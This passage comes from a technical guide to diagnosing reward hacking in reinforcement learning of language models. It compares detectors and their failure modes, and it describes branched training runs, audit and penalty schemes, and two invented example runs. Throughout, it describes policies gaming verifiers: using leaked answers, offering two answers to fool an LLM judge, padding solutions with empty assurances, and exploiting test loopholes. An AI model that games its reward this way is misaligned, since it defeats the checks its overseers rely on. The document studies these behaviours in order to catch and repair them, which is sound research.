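Moya and colleagues prove that no detector can be guaranteed to work from training records alone, so each of these methods needs information from another source. TRACE needs the least additional information, since it uses only the policy and the training verifier. To recognise hacking, it relies entirely on the assumption that shortcuts are quicker than solutions.

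| Detector | Extra assumption | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of reasoning | The judge can recognise a valid solution | Convincing errors; strict marking of small omissions |
| TRACE | Shortcuts need less reasoning, and the initial policy didn't use them | Guessable or memorised answers; missing reasoning |
| Gradient fingerprints | Hacked and honest responses form two clusters, and a reader can label them | Runs where hacking is very rare or almost universal |
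| Update direction | Honest learning keeps a steady direction | Changes in data or settings; hacking from the start |
| Linear probe | New hacks resemble the labelled examples | Exploits that nobody has labelled |

These assumptions are reasonable for a leaked answer but less safe for a policy that drifts toward sloppy reasoning that still reaches the correct answer. Such reasoning may be as long as a proper solution and come from much the same computation.

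### What planted loopholes leave open

Planted loopholes are useful because the researchers know which responses are hacked. They can't show how often hacking happens in ordinary runs, since the researchers made sure the exploit existed and was easy to reach. They also provide little evidence about timing, because most of these policies learned the shortcut within tens of steps, while a late plateau follows hundreds or thousands of steps of apparently healthy training.

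The published F1 scores may not carry over either. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacked responses and flags 10% of honest ones. Its flags are right 90% of the time if half of all responses are hacked, but only 16% of the time if 2% are. When hacking is only suspected, researchers should therefore use flags to choose which correct responses to read first, and also read a random sample of unflagged ones.

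Leaked answers are also an unusual shortcut for math, because a normal prompt contains little besides the problem. The closest natural equivalent is probably an answer the policy has memorized, as the Miracle Steps study suggests, and editing the prompt can't remove that.

The test that identified hacking in these experiments is easier to reuse than the detectors. It involves removing everything from the training prompts that isn't part of the problem, such as IDs, source names and metadata, and having the late checkpoint answer the same problems again. If accuracy drops sharply, the next step is to put the material back with misleading values and check whether the answers change to match. Neither step requires training or a judge to evaluate reasoning. A negative result rules out only the prompt as the source of the shortcut, so checking for memorized answers still requires problems with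 changed numbers.

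## Confirming the cause by changing the training run

An audit can show that the hacked share grew while accuracy levelled off, but it can't show that one caused the other. The policy may first have run out of correct answers to learn, so it could only raise its reward further through wrong answers the verifier accepted. In that case, a better verifier would reject those answers, but accuracy wouldn't improve.

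In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued training a programming model from one checkpoint under two auditing rules. On held-out problems, hacks made up at most 0.3% of responses under the first rule and 49% to 62% under the second, yet accuracy didn't differ detectably. The hacks must have replaced failed attempts, not correct ones. Hacking was widespread under the second rule, but it doesn't seem to have limited accuracy, at least over those 40 steps of training.

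A branched run tests for a cause directly. Researchers copy the plateau checkpoint and continue training each copy, called an arm, with one thing changed. The arms have the same training history up to the branch, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

### Designing the arms

Four arms cover the most likely causes. Each cause predicts a different result for accuracy, as scored by a checker that none of the arms trains on:

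| Arm | If hacking is the cause | If the signal has run out | If the optimiser settings are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Strong checker sets the reward | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Harder but solvable problems | Little change, or a brief rise | Rises | Little change |
| Changed learning rate or entropy setting | Little change | Little change, unless entropy collapse made the groups unanimous | Rises |

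The unchanged arm shows the effect of the extra steps alone, a comparison that Du and colleagues' learning-rate restart lacks. The optimiser should also be handled the same way in each arm. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of past gradients, and resetting them in only one arm would introduce a second difference.

Training arms that differ in several ways are hard to interpret, because small differences in a recipe can matter a lot. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same initial policy started hacking at very different times under different training recipes. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had stalled after 3,000 steps. With the original 16 rollouts per problem, its math score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 in 134 hours, while with 512 rollouts it reached 63.03 in 174 hours. An exhausted signal is a plausible cause of the stall, because larger groups are less often unanimous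 and the share of useful rollouts rose from 41% to 62%. But the 512-rollout arm also used a quarter as many problems per step and a higher learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

Each arm needs several seeds. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) continued one Llama checkpoint five times, varying only the randomness. The copies solved an average of 14.86% of the 696 problems that the checkpoint had failed, with a standard error of 0.44 points, which implies a standard deviation of about one point between copies. If accuracy varies by a similar amount, a comparison with three seeds per arm can detect a difference of roughly 2.2 points, and one with five can detect 1.7. Runs trained from the start usually vary more than copies of one checkpoint, so branching makes the comparison more sensitive, but the result applies only to the run that supplied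 the checkpoint.

Finally, researchers should write down a prediction for each arm before it starts, including a size and a deadline. For example, they might predict that the strong-checker arm will lead the unchanged arm by at least three points after 100 steps. Li and colleagues fixed the arms, main measure and decision rule for each comparison in advance, and gave all arms in a comparison the same problems at every step. For 16 runs, they also predicted whether hacking would fall below 2% or stay at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions were right, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds.

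### Repairing the reward

Egashira and colleagues, whose planted errors stalled or ruined training on decimal sums, also tried replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. When one step in every ten used the exact verifier, the errors that had caused plateaus only delayed learning, but accepting any response with "python" in it still led to collapse, though more slowly. Preventing that collapse required using the exact verifier every second step.

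In most cases, the repair worked even though the policy still learned the pattern that the faulty verifier accepted, and the policy combined that pattern with correct reasoning. Once the faulty verifier accepted nearly everything, the policy learned almost nothing from the steps that used it, so the steps that used the exact verifier determined what the policy learned. Egashira and colleagues alternated verifiers from the start of training, so their result doesn't show how quickly a policy recovers after it has stalled.

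Moya and colleagues corrected the update instead of replacing the verifier. They audited a random sample of accepted responses and used the resulting labels to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common. They removed the part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate, then subtracted the rest from each update.

After plain GRPO on the digit-replacement task, nearly every response was an accepted error. With the correction and a full audit, training from the same checkpoint reached 97.2% correct and cut accepted errors from 39.1% of responses to 1.7%. Auditing only a quarter of accepted responses still gave 95.2% correct, with 72 audits per run instead of 293. These figures are averages over five seeds. Because the arms started from the same checkpoint, the results are strong evidence that reinforcing accepted errors kept correctness low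 on this task, where the policy used the exploit from the start.

Li and colleagues found that whether auditing stops reward hacking can depend on which responses are audited. In their programming experiments, training started from a checkpoint where 24% of rollouts were hacks. They could audit a third of the accepted responses in each arm, and they penalized any hacks they caught. When they audited the groups with the fewest accepted responses first, hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When they audited groups in random order, hacking ended at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without any audits.

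GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, so catching a hack that is the only accepted response in its group prevents far more reinforcement than catching one of many accepted responses, though each takes a single check.

The size of the penalty mattered too. Suppose a group of eight contains two accepted hacks and six rejected responses. Each hack gets an advantage of +1.73. If a strong checker changes the hacks' reward from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the hacks. If the reward is −1, each hack gets an advantage of −1.73. When Li and colleagues audited every accepted response but only withheld the reward, late hacking was 21%, 1% and 8% in three seeds. The penalty removed it. An ordinary strong-checker arm may therefore take a long time to remove an exploit on problems that the policy can't solve.

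Moya and colleagues' random audits probably worked because each caught error had more influence. They divided the error's weight by the chance of being audited and made the correction at least as large as the ordinary update. Similar reweighting also suppressed hacking in Li and colleagues' experiments on Countdown-Code, but accuracy on held-out problems was 6 to 12 points lower than when they first audited the groups with few accepted responses.

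If the audit budget is too small, hacking can persist or drop only temporarily. Auditing 10% of accepted responses left hacking at 40% or more in two seeds, while auditing 20% nearly eliminated it. With the 10% budget and a much heavier penalty, hacking dropped to 2%, rose to 10% by the end of the 40 steps and reached 45% when training continued. Li and colleagues tested only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks where the strong checker was reliable.

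### True answers for a model that marks its own work

A few ground-truth answers can stabilise training even when the policy supplies its own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math. The model was asked whether each of its own answers was correct, and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

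Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The form of the reward may explain why as little as 1% was nearly enough. If the judge is given the true answer and assigns a wrong one a 0.1% chance of being correct, the reward is log 0.001, or about −6.9. On a problem without a true answer, wording that raises the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% increases the reward by only about 0.1. One problem with a known answer can therefore outweigh many without one. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 doesn't create this imbalance, so training with one might require a much larger share of true answers.

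### Restoring the training signal

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* includes an experiment close to the harder-problems arm. The researchers trained copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on a different set of 2,147 problems, and measured average accuracy on five math benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while training on problems from a harder dataset that it solved about half the time raised it by 3.4 points.

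A third copy trained on the first set again, but each prompt included the beginning of one of the model's own wrong solutions, cut at a point from which the model recovered about half the time. This added 3.9 points. The comparison with the first arm is the cleaner test of whether the training signal was exhausted, because both arms used the same problems, reference answers and verifier. When progress stopped again, new openings from the updated model's wrong solutions produced further gains.

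Harder problems for a stalled run should be chosen partly with the strong checker. If the policy is hacking, the training verifier can accept about half of the policy's answers to a problem even when all of them are wrong.

### Early stopping and distance penalties

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best probe accuracy and discarding later ones. It limits the damage from hacking, overfitting, or entropy collapse, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping early avoids the collapse without fixing the underlying weakness. When accuracy is flat rather than falling, early stopping mainly saves compute.

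A KL penalty has a similar limitation, because it can slow the spread of an exploit but also slows useful learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent recipes drop the penalty for rule-based rewards. If an arm with a stronger penalty stops declining, the penalty may have held back hacking, overfitting or unstable updates. If the reference model is the plateau checkpoint, the penalty helps preserve an exploit that the policy has already learned.

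Ackermann and colleagues instead propose gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the gradient. They argue that exploits often occur where a small change in a response changes the reward sharply. In their example, a small model learned to fool the judge grading its grade-school math answers. The gradient grew as hacking began and true reward collapsed, and the penalty prevented the collapse. In one of Moya and colleagues' simplified decision problems, however, accepted errors increased despite gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover exploits where the reward changes gradually, so this method is also a possible remedy rather than a diagnosis.

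### When an arm gives the wrong answer

A model may remain prone to reward hacking after the reward is fixed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks whose tests had three known loopholes. When 40% of responses were hacks, they copied the checkpoint and continued training with different rewards. With a complete set of tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the faulty tests, and hacking rose to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

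Some of the difference may come from the longer training, because a model that programs better might find the loopholes sooner. A model trained on the complete tests from the start would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, a low hack rate after a repair is weak evidence that the policy has unlearned the exploit.

**The repair may miss another exploit.** When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the third, which then accounted for 49% to 61% of responses. If a strong-checker arm fixes only the error found in the audit, accuracy can stay flat even though hacking is the cause of the plateau.

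**A failed recovery doesn't rule out hacking, because the policy may be too damaged to recover.** *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) resumed training with verified rewards after three runs in which the reward came from the model itself. Entropy had collapsed by the later checkpoints. Within 40 steps, training from two of these checkpoints came within half a point of the accuracy reached from earlier ones, but training from the third peaked at 13.9% and then fell to 12.9%.

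**A stricter checker changes the difficulty.** It turns some groups whose responses were all accepted into mixed ones, which can restart learning even if the extra rejections are unrelated to correctness. A control arm can test for this by withholding rewards from randomly chosen accepted responses, at the same rate on each problem as the stricter checker. If accuracy rises only with the stricter checker, its information about correctness is probably the cause. The stricter checker may also accept correct answers that the old one rejected. Applying it only to responses that the old checker accepts keeps this effect out of the comparison.

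**The overall hacked share can change even when behaviour on each problem stays the same.** Li, Pandey and Chen calculated that an idealised update would raise the overall share in their multiplication task by 5.7 points without changing the share on any problem, because the update gives more weight to problems where accepted errors are relatively common. Arms should therefore be compared problem by problem.

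**Two causes may act together.** On the decimal sums, near misses earned so much reward that they left little training signal. A strong checker and harder problems might both help such a run, and adding an arm with both changes can show how the causes interact. Suppose the strong checker alone adds four points and harder problems alone add one. The causes are probably separate if both changes together add five points, but if they add nine, each cause was limiting the benefit of fixing the other.

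### Two invented runs with the same accuracy curve

The table below illustrates the whole diagnosis with two invented runs. In both, accuracy on a 500-problem probe set rises from 57% at step 400 to 62% at step 600 and is still 62% at step 1,000. Run A uses a language model as its verifier, and run B uses hand-written rules. In cells with two values, the first is from step 400 and the second is from step 1,000.

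| Test | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Paired change in accuracy, steps 600 to 1,000 | +0.2 points (95% interval −0.9 to +1.3) | +0.1 points (−1.0 to +1.2) |
| Lenient score, truncation and learning rate | All steady | All steady |
| Training reward | 60%, then 84% | 88%, then 96% |
| Unanimous groups of eight | 30%, then 45% | 64%, then 88% |
| Entropy, and mismatch between training and inference | Both steady | Both steady |
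| Memorisation | Still in its first pass through the data | Third pass, but reward on unseen problems of the same kind is 95% |
| Wrong answers among 200 accepted | 10, then 52 | 2, then 2 |
| Correct answers among 200 rejected | 1, then 1 | 4, then 9 |
| Kind of accepted error | Offers two answers, one of them right; the judge accepts this on 70% of other problems | Wrong reference answers, with no common pattern |
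| pass@64 at step 1,000 (82% for the base model) | 81% | 82% |
| Gain over the base model on fresh problems | Similar to the gain on the probe set | Similar to the gain on the probe set |
| Accuracy with only the problem in the prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correct answers that appear without a derivation | 4%, then 5% | 3%, then 3% |
| Unchanged arm | +0.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Strong-checker arm | +5.2 points | +0.4 points |
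| Harder-problems arm | +0.8 points | +4.7 points |
| Higher-learning-rate arm | −0.3 points | +0.5 points |

The last four rows give the change in probe accuracy after 150 more steps, averaged over three seeds.

The plateau is real in both runs, since the intervals exclude a two-point gain. Both policies also have room to improve, because their pass@64 scores include many problems that they solve only occasionally. Neither run shows signs of a shortcut behind its correct answers.

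The training log shows that by step 1,000, 88% of run B's groups provide no training signal. According to a strong checker, nearly all the answers in run B's fully accepted groups are correct, so the problems really have become too easy. In run A, more than half of the groups still provide a signal, and the run is in its first pass through the data, so neither an exhausted signal nor memorisation explains its plateau well.

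The audit gives the likely explanation for run A. At step 600, the reward was 69% and the hacked share was already 10%, so true accuracy was 0.69 × 0.90, or 62%. At step 1,000, the reward was 84% and the hacked share was 26%, so true accuracy was again 62%. Accepted errors account for the entire rise in reward between these steps, and their share began to grow before accuracy levelled off.

The arms confirm both diagnoses. Run A improves when the reward depends on a single correct answer, and run B improves when its problems are harder. To check whether a change in difficulty caused run A's gain, the team adds an arm that withholds the same proportion of rewards at random. That arm gains only 0.5 points, so hacking is the best explanation for run A's plateau.

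The team fixes run B by adding new, harder problems. For run A, it keeps the strong checker and later trains a disposable copy of the model with the old judge. If double answers return within a few dozen steps, the model can still easily relearn the exploit, and the team should keep auditing for it whenever the verifier changes.
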